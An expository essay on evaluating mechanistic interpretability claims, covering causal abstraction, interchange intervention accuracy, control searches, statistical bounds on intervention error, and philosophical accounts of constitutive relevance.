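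It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize a complex map. Researchers who trained probes on networks' activations debated the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it. An absolute limit on complexity would not help with the circuit above, because its map contains only a single comparison, yet that comparison is everything the algorithm does after computing B1 and B2. A sensible penalty would have to compare the computation done by the map with the computation that the algorithm attributes to the network. Until researchers agree on how to do this, plotting IIA against the size of the map is more informative than reporting the best score.

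### What counts as implementing a computation

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a philosophical version of this problem much earlier. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is enough, then almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the physical parts must also have the right causal relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger form of the old argument, because under the theorem implementation is trivial even when causal requirements of this sort are met.

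The paper accepts much of this conclusion. It proposes that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some invertible change of variables. It tentatively treats this condition as sufficient too, because such a map tells an experimenter how to control the system through concepts like "same shape", one variable at a time. On this view the theorem is partly good news, since it guarantees that such controls exist. The paper adds that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in practice, but this is true of only some of their searches, and many of the others reached nearly perfect IIA.

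This kind of control is not enough to support a constitution claim. To set B2 in the circuit, the experimenter has to compare two values and write the result into D2. No part of the circuit makes this comparison on an ordinary run. If a constitution claim covers the parts that make up the computation, the map must not supply a part that the circuit lacks. The paper acknowledges that one might not want to call this circuit an implementation of the algorithm, and that its criterion needs stricter limits on maps when the aim is to predict new behaviour.

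### Several algorithms for one network

Even a search conducted honestly may not identify a single algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, an algorithm that records whether each pair matches and one that records only whether the first pair does can both be correct, because the second leaves out a variable.

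The choice of mapping matters more when the algorithms split the computation into different steps. Sutter and colleagues gave networks six objects and the task of deciding whether the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. The "And-Or" algorithm checks the middle pair separately from the two outer pairs. The "And-Or-And" algorithm combines the middle pair with each outer pair, then checks whether either combination holds. They trained one network to follow each algorithm, with the algorithm's variables in the second layer, and then searched for both algorithms in both networks. With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained to follow fit better than the other from that layer on. With RevNets, the difference almost disappeared.

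Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying it or fitting an algorithm. They first make variants of each network by altering components that do not contribute to its behaviour on the task. Then they check whether a network's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Their score, *congruity*, is 1 if there is no such tendency and 0 if the network's representations are always more similar to those of its own variants.

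They tested the method on transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier reports that the two families use different circuits.

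This method lets a researcher compare an unfamiliar network with one whose algorithm she knows, without training a map that could compute the algorithm itself. The dispute over linearity remains, though, because Sun and Toneva measure resemblance by how well a linear transformation turns one network's representations into the other's. For pretrained models, they also need to know in advance which components belong to the circuit.

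### Comparing the result with a control search

None of these replies makes a small error informative by itself. A researcher can run the same search in cases where her claim should fail. She can use an untrained copy of the network to see how far the search can lower the error without anything learned in training, and a rival algorithm for the same task to see whether the search can tell one computation from another. The results from Sutter and colleagues include both kinds of control.

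| Search | IIA for the claim | Control | IIA for the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map, network trained to follow And-Or-And | about 100% | And-Or in the same network | about 75% |
| Linear map, network trained to follow And-Or | about 100% | And-Or-And in the same network | about 65% |
| RevNet, either of these networks | about 100% | the other algorithm | about 100% |
| RevNet, Pythia 410M, names may recur | about 100% | untrained copy | about 100% |
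| RevNet, Pythia 410M, new names | about 100% | untrained copy | low |

The claims all have the same score, but the score is evidence for only some of them. In the third and fourth rows, the search would have succeeded whether or not the trained network runs the proposed algorithm. The network may well run it, but the search result is not evidence that it does. In the other rows, the evidence is the difference between the two scores.

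Neither control can replace the other. An untrained copy can't show which of two algorithms the trained network uses, and a rival helps only if its predictions differ on the swaps in the test. In the toy pair, the algorithm that returns a + (b + c) is a useful rival because no map gets it above 62.5%. The description that includes the check on h2 doesn't help, because it agrees with the plain algorithm on every natural setting.

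The control must also get the same map family, number of coordinates, training data and effort as the claim. Effort is easy to overlook. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the untrained Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then fell suddenly. Stopping at step 5,000 would have produced a failed control and made the claim about the trained network look stronger than it was.

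## Estimating the error from a finite number of tests

Even with a good control, the error a researcher reports is only an estimate. Error is defined as an average or a maximum over all allowed interventions and contexts, but researchers run some of them and report the share that failed. The two numbers can be equal if the task is small. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. This task has 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source inputs, few enough to test them all, but most tasks require a sample.

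### A run without failures

Suppose 1,000 swaps all succeed, and the researcher drew them independently from the population her claim covers. If a share e of that population fails, n tests in a row succeed with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small clinical trials, gives the upper limit that follows when n patients have no adverse event. At 95% confidence it is

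e ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. For 1,000 tests the limit is 0.3%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a run without failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

This limits the expected error but not the worst-case error. If one intervention in a million fails, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about three million tests. If the distance is always 0 or 1, the worst-case error is 1 even though every test succeeded. If h1 and h2 in the toy network differ in one realisation out of a thousand, more than a third of researchers who ran 1,000 tests would see no failure.

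When errors are graded, a researcher can estimate a value between the average and the maximum, such as the error that 99% of tests stay below. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 1,049 independent tests are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. Using the sample's 99.95th percentile to bound the true 99.9th percentile with 99.9% probability takes 31,236 tests. In their million tests of the circuit for indirect object identification, the average divergence from the full model was 5.15, the 99th percentile was 9.25, and the largest value was 14.64, though a larger sample could contain a higher one. Many of the worst inputs involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic objects.

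Their million tests were not independent, because they combined each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, so a single odd input can affect a thousand pairs. They therefore calculate confidence as if they had only 1,000 samples, which they consider cautious. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes a similar precaution by counting unique pairs of matched inputs rather than runs of the model. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole pairs 1,000 times and recalculating the score each time. This works when only some tests succeed. If every test succeeds, every resample gives the same perfect score, and the researcher needs the exact limit above.

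Only a proof or an exhaustive test can bound the worst case. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and a proposed circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the outputs of the network and circuit differ by at most a chosen amount for every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given image. A second version of the proof lets the parts outside the circuit take any combination of values that some input in the region produces. The researchers obtained such guarantees for standard vision models, whereas tiny input changes could break circuits that other methods had selected by sampling. The guarantees apply only within the chosen regions, and they compare a network with a circuit rather than with an algorithm.

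### Bounds that allow for looking at the results

Researchers rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They check the score after a few hundred swaps, then stop if it looks good or search for more cases like the failures they have found. An ordinary confidence interval does not account for this, because each check is another chance to get a good score by luck.

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, estimates the expected value of a score that ranges from 0 to 1, for stated distributions of inputs and interventions. If the score is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the IIA for the whole population. The method produces a *confidence sequence*, which gives an interval after every test. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can stop testing whenever she likes.

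The simplest construction starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of tests and the range of the score. If the number of tests is fixed in advance at 1,000, the margin is 4.3 percentage points either way. To cover every possible stopping point, the method divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all of them, giving the nth a share proportional to 1/n². The margin after 1,000 tests is then 9.5 points.

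A second construction uses an imaginary bettor and is much more efficient when the results vary little. For each candidate value m of the failure rate, the bettor starts with a fortune of 1 and bets against m. Each test multiplies the fortune by

1 + stake × (result − m),

where the result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the stake depends only on earlier tests. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, and the fortune has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method therefore rejects every m for which it does. Suppose m is 10% and every swap succeeds. With the largest stake allowed, −½, the fortune grows by 5% per test and passes 20 after 62 tests. In Asiaee's experiments this took 64 tests when the "simplified" network was an unchanged copy of the original.

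| Successful tests needed, with no failures | To show IIA of at least 90% | To show IIA of at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact limit, number of tests fixed in advance | 29 | 59 |
| Confidence sequence from betting | 64 | 125 |
| Confidence sequence from Hoeffding's inequality | 889 | 4,172 |

Searching for failures requires another correction, because a plain average over tests chosen for their difficulty would overstate the failure rate. The researcher draws each intervention from a mixture, for example 70% from the stated distribution and 30% from one that favours suspected failures. She then weights each result by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the mixture, so that the average still estimates the failure rate under the stated distribution. If an intervention has a probability of 1% under the stated distribution and 50% under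 the other, she draws it 15.7% of the time and counts each failure as 0.064 of a failure.

These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The score has a fixed range, so the researcher must cap unbounded measures.
- The inputs are independent draws from the stated distribution. She may search for difficult interventions, including difficult source inputs, but not for difficult base inputs.
- She chooses how to draw each intervention before she sees its result.
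- She settles on the explanation before the tests. If she picks the best of K candidates, each one gets only 1/K of the permitted chance of error.

With 100 candidates, the limit after 1,000 successes rises from 0.3% to 0.76%. A search over rotations of a layer has infinitely many candidates, so the researcher cannot divide the error among them and needs fresh inputs to test the alignment she finds.

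Asiaee tried the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, comparing the network with simplified versions that kept some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version with 256 units had an estimated IIA of 0.990. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify an IIA of at least 0.90, and the Hoeffding method needed 1,141. When the chance of a swap was 50%, the same version scored 0.689, and no simplified version reached 0.90. Changing the intervention distribution lowered the score by 0.30, while the margin of sampling error after 5,000 tests was under 0.05.

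The method was also efficient on GPT-2 Small. Asiaee tested circuits for indirect object identification by corrupting the input and measuring how much of the model's normal preference for the right name each circuit restored. A circuit of 13 attention heads restored an estimated 97.2%, and the betting method certified at least 95% after 357 tests. Three of those heads alone restored 96.4% and passed the same threshold after 840 tests, so a high certified score does not establish whether the other ten are part of the mechanism.

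In 500 simulated evaluations in which the researcher looked at the results after every ten tests and could stop early, the betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time, above the guaranteed 95%. An adaptive search, which learned from earlier failures, needed more tests than ordinary random sampling. It needed a median of 118 tests rather than 88 to show that a poor explanation had an IIA below 0.70, and 3,800 rather than 1,217 to show that a good explanation had an IIA above 0.90. Asiaee concludes that adaptive search is more useful for finding failures than for certifying success, but each method was run only five times, so even its advantage in finding failures is uncertain.

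Asiaee claims to solve the problem of estimating a quantity, but not the problem of deciding whether it is the right quantity. For joint swaps in the toy network, the betting method would certify an IIA of at least 95% after about 125 tests, even though the algorithm omits the check.

### What an average hides

Even an accurate estimate of IIA can be hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of 70% means that an analysis is mostly successful or that the algorithm could be completely misleading.

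Suppose a swap succeeds exactly when the base and the source both lie in a region that holds a share p of the inputs. Two random inputs both lie there with probability p², so the IIA is p². An IIA of 81% can therefore mean perfect agreement on 90% of the inputs. This is the largest possible share, because perfect agreement on a share p makes the IIA at least p², so p is at most the square root of the IIA. If each swap instead fails independently with probability 19%, the largest set with perfect agreement among 1,000 inputs would have only about 20 members.

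Early work on causal abstraction in networks looked for the largest set of inputs on which the abstraction held perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same set. They instead require a chosen level of IIA and assign different groups of inputs to different algorithms. They define the *strength* of a hypothesis as the share of inputs assigned to an algorithm with some internal structure. The remaining inputs go to a trivial model that computes the answer in one step and so doesn't describe what happens inside the network. In a Boolean task with 64 inputs, single algorithms covered at most half the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while one combination of two algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%.

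### Sorting inputs by how their swaps turn out

Li Puyin and colleagues, in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such regions with a recipe of four steps.

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Run swaps between all pairs in a sample of inputs, and link two inputs if the swaps succeed in both directions. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Remove this group, or *bucket*, and repeat if necessary.
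4. Train a classifier to predict from an input's features which bucket it belongs to.

Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and adds one input at a time.

For their first task, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(x and y) or z", where x, y and z are comparisons between symbols and each is true half the time. They found a site where IIA for the final answer was about 0.78. The search divided the inputs by whether "x and y" was true, and IIA was high within both buckets and low between them, as expected if the site held only z. Swaps would then always succeed when "x and y" had the same value in both inputs, which happens in 62.5% of pairs, and would succeed half the time otherwise, for an IIA of about 0.81. Li and colleagues added "x and y" to the algorithm as a separate variable, repeated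 the procedure, and recovered x as a further step.

The second task used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt had ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model uses the statement's position in the list to find the answer. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The well-explained bucket contained mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the other bucket contained mostly questions about the six in between. If all positions are equally common, the well-explained bucket holds about 40% of the inputs, but pairs inside it make up only 16% of all pairs.

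The third task was to find a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that encodes the language spoken in a city but not the city's country, continent or time zone.

| Task | All inputs together | Inside the buckets found | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | IIA about 78% | high IIA in both buckets | low IIA between the buckets |
| Statements in a list | 24% of pairs linked | IIA 98% on new inputs chosen by a classifier | positional account fails for many middle statements |
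| Language of a city | IIA 14.3%, about 10% of pairs linked | IIA about 98% for English-speaking and for Spanish-speaking cities | very low IIA |

The three results in the middle column differ in strength as evidence. In the bucket of English-speaking cities, swapping one city's language for another's should not change the answer, so an intervention that did nothing would score 100%. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. The logic bucket in which "x and y" is true has the same weakness, because its answer is always "true". By contrast, the bucket for statements in a list contains four positions, so about three quarters of its swaps should change the answer.

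### Choosing the region after seeing the results

This procedure can make the hypothesis look more accurate than it is. The search keeps inputs because their swaps succeeded, which guarantees a high IIA among them. Even if the failures were random, the search would find a group of about 20 inputs whose swaps all succeed. But no feature would identify which new inputs belong to that group, so the IIA on new inputs would return to 81%.

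The safeguard is to choose the region on one set of inputs and measure IIA on another. The rule for membership must not use the results of swaps on the new inputs, so the recipe needs a classifier. For the statements in a list, Li and colleagues tried two classifiers on unseen inputs. One used only the statement's position, and the inputs it selected had an IIA of 90%, with 81% of pairs linked. The other used features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the model's activations, and the inputs it selected had an IIA of 98%, with 97% of pairs linked. These scores are good evidence that the region is real. For the cities, they report that a classifier predicted the buckets with 90% accuracy, which shows that the buckets have a recognisable boundary but is less direct evidence than measuring IIA on new cities.

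A less accurate rule can be better for stating a claim if readers can understand which cases it covers. They can do this with "the model uses position for the first three statements and the last", but not with a rule based on hundreds of internal features. With either kind of rule, the researcher should report the share of inputs she leaves out, because the held-out score supports a claim about the region the rule selects, not her original claim about every position.

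She also has to split the data by input, because pairs that share an input with the first set are not new tests. The held-out set may provide less evidence than it seems to. A hundred new inputs in the region give 9,900 ordered pairs of different inputs, but they can be divided into only 50 pairs with no input in common. If she tests one swap in each of the 50 pairs and all succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate inside the region is 5.8%.

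## What error would license a constitution claim

Suppose a researcher has found an alignment, measured a small error and estimated it honestly. She still needs an argument to get from there to the claim that these parts of the network constitute this computation. Its premises would be roughly these:

- The aligned parts are parts of the network and are active when it performs the task.
- The error is at most ε over a stated set of interventions.
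- That set covers the conditions her claim is about.
- The family of maps she searched is not so rich that any algorithm would pass.

The conclusion is that the computation consists in the parts working together. This does not follow from the premises by logic alone, because they describe what happens after interventions, not what the computation is. Philosophers of biology have argued over a similar step since Craver proposed mutual manipulability in 2007.

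### Intervening on a whole and on its parts

Craver's test requires an experimenter to change a part by changing the phenomenon, using what James Woodward calls an *ideal intervention*, which changes its target and affects the other variable only through that target. Baumgartner and Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can intervene on a phenomenon in this way. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, illustrates this with a mouse that has to find a platform hidden under the surface of a pool. The phenomenon is the mouse's navigation, and one component is its hippocampus, which generates a map of the space. The navigation cannot change unless something in the mouse changes, so anything that alters the navigation also alters some component, and not through the navigation. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed.

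Craver and colleagues set out the three ways in which critics tried to draw the causal arrows. The intervention might change the whole, which then changes the part, or the reverse. Both options make a part and its whole cause and effect, which Craver and most of his critics reject. In the third option, the intervention changes the part and the whole separately, but then it is not an ideal intervention.

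Several philosophers have tried to rescue the test. According to Krickel, Leuridan accepts that constitutive relevance is a special kind of causal relevance. Woodward relaxed his definition so that an intervention may also change whatever its target depends on non-causally, but constitution then passes his test for causation. Romero's criterion is fat-handedness, which requires every intervention on the phenomenon to change a component too, and every intervention on a component to change the phenomenon too. The second requirement looks too strict, because a phenomenon can be realised in several ways, and some changes to a component then make no difference to it. Krickel proposes that components are causally related to temporal parts of the phenomenon, not to the whole.

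A commuting diagram avoids the objection because it never requires a researcher to change the high-level variable S while holding the hidden units h1 and h2 fixed. S and the units belong to separate causal models. The researcher sets S in the algorithm and the units in the network, and the intervention map pairs the two interventions.

The difficulty returns in another form. Changing a whole always means changing some of its parts, so someone must choose which parts to change, as with LDL and HDL in the cholesterol example, and the error depends on that choice.

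### Matched interlevel experiments

In 2021 Craver and colleagues replied by treating a phenomenon as a process with an input and an output. For the worm, these are the tap on the head and the backward movement. Experimenters intervene only on stages of this process, never on the whole. To show that a component is constitutively relevant, it is enough that they

- start the process while suppressing the component, and find that the output changes or does not occur,
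- stimulate the component, and find that the output occurs, and
- start the process, obtain the output, and find that the component is active.

The activities in these experiments must also match, meaning that they are of the same kind and in overlapping ranges. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing with a hair cannot, so an experiment at that intensity would not show what the neuron contributes to the response to touch. Craver and colleagues concede that their matching condition is still vague. They think these experiments work because constitutive relevance is *causal betweenness*, in which the input acts on the component and the component acts on the output.

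An interchange intervention combines two of these experiments and makes the match exact. Running the network on the source input shows what value the part takes when the process starts. Copying that value into the base run stimulates the part in the same way. The algorithm then specifies which output each value should produce, which the matched experiments leave open.

The matching condition also supports using natural states, since it discounts values that no input produces. But it applies to one component at a time. In the toy network, setting h1 to 2 while h2 stays at 1 satisfies the condition because each value occurs when the network runs normally, but the two never occur together.

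Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, answer with a system that passes all three experiments even though no influence travels from input to output through X, the component under test. Another component, Y, always copies the input. Everything in the system is either on or off, except for a background condition with three values.

| Background | Component X | Output |
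|---|---|---|
| 1 | always on | on if X and Y are both on |
| 2 | off unless somebody stimulates it | on if X is on |
| 3 | copies the input | copies Y |

In background 1, suppressing X stops the output. In background 2, stimulating X produces the output. In background 3, the input turns X on and the output occurs. The values of X match throughout, but the input affects X only in background 3, where X does not affect the output.

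Swaps would expose this. In backgrounds 1 and 3, the output always equals the input signal. Restricting the test to these two backgrounds gives four possible inputs, counting the background as part of the input, and 16 pairs of base and source. If X carries the input signal to the output, as claimed, then after a swap of X the output should equal the source's signal. It does so in nine of the 16 pairs (56%), compared with eight without a swap. The matched experiments can still pass with three successes in three different backgrounds, because each has to succeed in only one background, whereas a diagram has to commute for every base and source in the test.

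Another of Baumgartner and Casini's objections does apply to commuting diagrams. The matched experiments can identify components but can't rule any candidate out, because a candidate that fails them may still be a component. Craver's original test was meant to exclude mere correlates. For instance, blood flow in the brain rises when people perform a cognitive task, but they can still perform it if an experimenter prevents the rise. Similarly, a perfect IIA provides no information about the units outside the alignment. If an explanation should include all and only the working parts, the researcher has to disturb the units she left out as well as swap the ones she included.

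Another objection is that constitution has turned into ordinary causation. Tapping a worm changes the input to the process, but changing the phenomenon itself, the relation between input and output, would require rewiring the worm's brain. Similarly, a swap changes the values passing through a network but not its weights. How much this matters depends on whether a computation is anything more than a causal organisation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, and on that view the objection describes the theory correctly but doesn't refute it.

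### Parts and wholes that never come apart

Baumgartner and Casini think constitution is a separate relation, and they define it by the very impossibility that sank the original test. According to their *No De-Coupling* theory, a component is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to a set of components such that

- the members are spatiotemporal parts of the phenomenon,
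- every cause of the phenomenon is also, by a separate path, a cause of at least one member,
- no member is superfluous, and
- this coupling survives whatever further causes of the phenomenon anybody adds to the analysis.

One argument for constitution is an inference to the best explanation. The phenomenon and its parts change together, and a purely causal model can reproduce these data by giving the phenomenon and its parts common causes. However, such a model can't explain why nobody ever finds a cause that changes the phenomenon and none of the parts, whereas constitution would. The evidence is inductive, since it consists of repeated failures to change the phenomenon without changing any of its parts.

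Şerban and Holm argue in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* that this theory describes research on memory better than mutual manipulability does. Their example is long-term potentiation, a lasting change at synapses that may contribute to spatial learning. Neuroscientists record electrical signals in the hippocampus while animals learn, and they saturate synapses to see how this affects behaviour. These experiments manipulate the whole and the part in turn on Craver's account, but are attempts to separate the two on the newer one.

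The toy network shows how demanding the last condition is. Take h1 and c, the two quantities that the plain algorithm adds. From one input to another, the output never changes unless h1 or c does. But a researcher who sets h2 alone changes the output and leaves h1 and c as they were, which breaks the coupling. Adding h2 to the set restores it against every intervention on the units that feed the output. (Overwriting the output unit would break it again, so one has to treat the output as the end of the process and not as a further place to intervene.)

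Joint swaps of h1 and h2 would never have revealed the break. The two theories therefore differ on whether a researcher may restrict her tests. Matching gives her a reason to prefer values that occur naturally, but No De-Coupling does not, because it requires an unbreakable coupling, and a coupling that only natural causes preserve can be broken.

Unbreakable coupling also proves nothing if the phenomenon is just the high-level variable. The state map calculates S from h1, so S cannot change unless h1 does, whatever the network computes. Total cholesterol is also tied to LDL and HDL this way, but is a poor variable for predicting heart disease. The coupling is evidence only if the researcher can identify the phenomenon independently, for example by the network's answers.

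### Whether the aligned parts do the work

Even an error of zero does not guarantee that the algorithm's variables are aligned with the right parts of the network. Suppose the algorithm has only the variables S, c and O, and we align S with the input units a and b instead of the hidden units. Whatever values we give a and b, the network returns their sum plus c, as the algorithm does. The error is therefore zero over every setting of the aligned units, and every setting is natural because each combination of a and b occurs on some input.

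This alignment is correct as a causal claim, because the output depends on a and b only through their sum. But it fails as a constitution claim, because the network's inputs are not part of the process that adds them. Craver and colleagues place a mechanism's input and output outside the mechanism. The rule that parts must not overlap would exclude this alignment only if the algorithm also included a and b as variables. The researcher therefore needs separate evidence that the parts she proposes are active between input and output.

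Components that never change are a less clear case. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the two pedal cranks. Removing it stops the bicycle from working, but pedalling does not alter it and stimulating it cannot drive the bicycle. Craver and colleagues count the bracket as part of the mechanism and conclude that their experiments are sufficient but not necessary. Baumgartner and Casini reply that gravity, moderate temperatures and oxygen would then qualify too, unless one limits the candidates to parts of the bicycle. On their own theory, the bracket is not a constituent of the bicycle's movement, because the two have no common causes.

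In the toy network, the difference between h1 and h2 is similar to a bracket. It is zero on every input, and correct addition depends on its staying zero. If standing conditions are constituents, a description that omits the comparison is incomplete. Otherwise, one could defend the plain algorithm as a description of everything that varies. But this defence is weaker for the network than for the bicycle, because h2 is not a standing condition. It changes whenever a + b does, and the output equation uses its value on every run.

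Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other usually keeps blood plasma concentration steady, so the removal has no visible effect even though both kidneys normally do the work. In a network with two interchangeable units, swapping one unit's value might likewise change nothing. A low IIA for a part, such as h1 in the toy network, is therefore weak evidence that the part is idle.

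If the map is complicated, it may be unclear what the parts are. Under a linear map, a value of a variable corresponds to a region of activation space. The circuit from the discussion of mappings, which computes D1 (whether the first pair matches) and D2 (the complete answer), is harder to describe this way. To set the algorithm's judgement of the first pair to "match", a researcher has to fix D1 at 1 and also give D2 a new equation that depends only on the second pair. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* concludes that an operation on the circuit, not a set of its states, represents the judgement. An operation that an experimenter performs is hardly a part of the circuit, so the constitution claim is doubtful however small the error is.

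Requiring the parts to represent something would not exclude such cases. The paper considers three conditions for a part to represent a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. It finds that the circuit satisfies all three. The researcher therefore can't replace the premise about maps with one about representation, and she still needs either a limit on the maps or a control search that fails.

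### Error in the test and error in use

The premises about error and coverage must be assessed together, because a small error is weak evidence about conditions the test did not include. Mutual manipulability already addresses this by specifying changes "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation". When errors range from 0 to 1, one can calculate how much a gap in coverage could affect the overall error. The rule below is an elementary calculation and does not come from any of the works discussed here.

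Let P be the distribution over cases in the test and Q the distribution over the cases that the claim covers. A case x is a combination of a context and an intervention, and e(x) is its error. The expected error in the test is ε. The *total variation distance* δ between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of cases. Then

error in use − ε = Σₓ ( Q(x) − P(x) ) · e(x).

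Cases that are rarer in use than in the test cannot increase this sum. For the others, e(x) is at most 1, so the sum is at most the total amount by which Q exceeds P, which equals δ. Therefore

error in use ≤ ε + δ.

If the researcher can tolerate an expected error of t in use, it is enough that

ε ≤ t − δ.

When δ is larger than t, no test result is good enough, not even a perfect one.

In the toy pair, the error depends only on the values of h1, h2 and c, so we can treat each combination of these values as a case. Joint swaps of h1 and h2 have an error of 0 and produce the same cases as ordinary runs, in the same proportions if all inputs are equally likely.

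| What the claim covers | ε | δ | Limit on the error in use | Actual error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary running | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but h1 and h2 differ in 1% of cases | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All nine settings of h1 and h2, equally likely | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Only the setting h1 = 2, h2 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, six of the nine settings never occur in the test, and together they have a probability of 2/3. The network is wrong in all six, so the error equals the limit, and no tighter limit can be proved without further assumptions. A claim about ordinary running passes at any tolerance, but a claim about all settings of the hidden units fails because it has to hold for every distribution Q, including the one in the last row.

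The limit is based on the worst possible error in every case that the test underrepresents, so it is often far too pessimistic. In Asiaee's experiment with handwritten digits, raising the chance that each unit was swapped from 10% to 50% increased the error from 0.01 to 0.31. With hundreds of units, the two distributions of swaps hardly overlap, so δ is close to 1 and the limit would have allowed almost any error. A claim that misses this threshold is unproven but may still be true, so the researcher's best response is to test the new conditions directly.

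The value of δ also depends on how finely one describes the cases. If a case in the toy pair includes the complete input as well as the hidden units, joint swaps differ from ordinary running by 5/8, because most swaps combine an input with a sum from a different input. The finer description doesn't change the error, so the coarser one gives a tighter limit on it. One may ignore a detail only if one knows that it cannot affect the error.

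Since ε is usually estimated from a sample, one can account for sampling error by using the upper confidence limit for ε, which is 0.3% after 1,000 successes in a row. If δ is 2%, the error in use is then at most 2.3%, which is acceptable if t is 5%. Finding δ is harder. Nobody knows Q in advance for a model that somebody will later fine-tune or steer. The researcher may still know that some share of use falls outside anything her test could produce, and δ is at least that share.

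### Four positions on the threshold

The rule does not specify a value for t. Experimenters use particular thresholds, such as the 90% and 95% that Asiaee certifies or the 98% that Li Puyin and colleagues require within a bucket. These thresholds set the target for a test or a search, but the experimenters give no argument that parts that score above them constitute a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a criterion for implementation but no margin of error.

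Its criterion requires an exact abstraction, which implies that the margin is zero. The No De-Coupling theory is just as strict, because a single cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any of the proposed parts breaks their coupling. This position assumes that a unit either belongs to the mechanism or doesn't, with no degrees in between.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* gives a reason to resist that conclusion. It describes patterns of wind and sea surface temperature as constituting El Niño, although the high-level model of El Niño only approximates what they do. Both can be true if we distinguish what the parts constitute from how well a model describes it. The winds and temperatures make up the actual event completely, and the error is in the description. Similarly, the toy network's units constitute whatever the network does, and zero error is necessary only for the claim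 that what it does is exactly this algorithm. Baumgartner and Casini also allow for degrees in the description, since an explanation can come more or less close to naming all and only the constituents.

How good a description has to be might depend on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They say that someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system may need a very precise explanation, while someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may manage with a rougher one. They do not treat maximal precision as the ideal, because such an explanation would also capture a lot of noise. They add that how researchers choose to measure precision depends on their values too.

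This is a sensible way to choose t, and the derived rule shows what the choice commits her to. But it can't determine which parts belong to the mechanism, since whether the network reads h2 doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to agree, because they think there is something definite for an explanation to match. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not just its outputs, match the model's activations at each layer.

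Others might set no absolute threshold and ask only whether the claim does better than rival claims. This position is implicit in the use of control searches and in Feucht and colleagues' acceptance of 40% agreement for swaps between different tasks. It also fits the idea of constitution as the best explanation, since "best" is comparative. Comparison is necessary because an IIA of 80% can be impressive or worthless, depending on the score without any intervention.

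But the best available hypothesis can still be wrong. On natural states, the plain algorithm for the toy network easily beats the rival that computes a + (b + c), yet it omits the check on h2. The description that includes the check would be the better explanation, but it ties with the plain algorithm on those states. A comparison can find the right description only if someone has thought of it and the tests can distinguish it from the others. Even then, a researcher who plans to rely on the winner needs to know its error in use, which she can't infer from its win over a worse algorithm.

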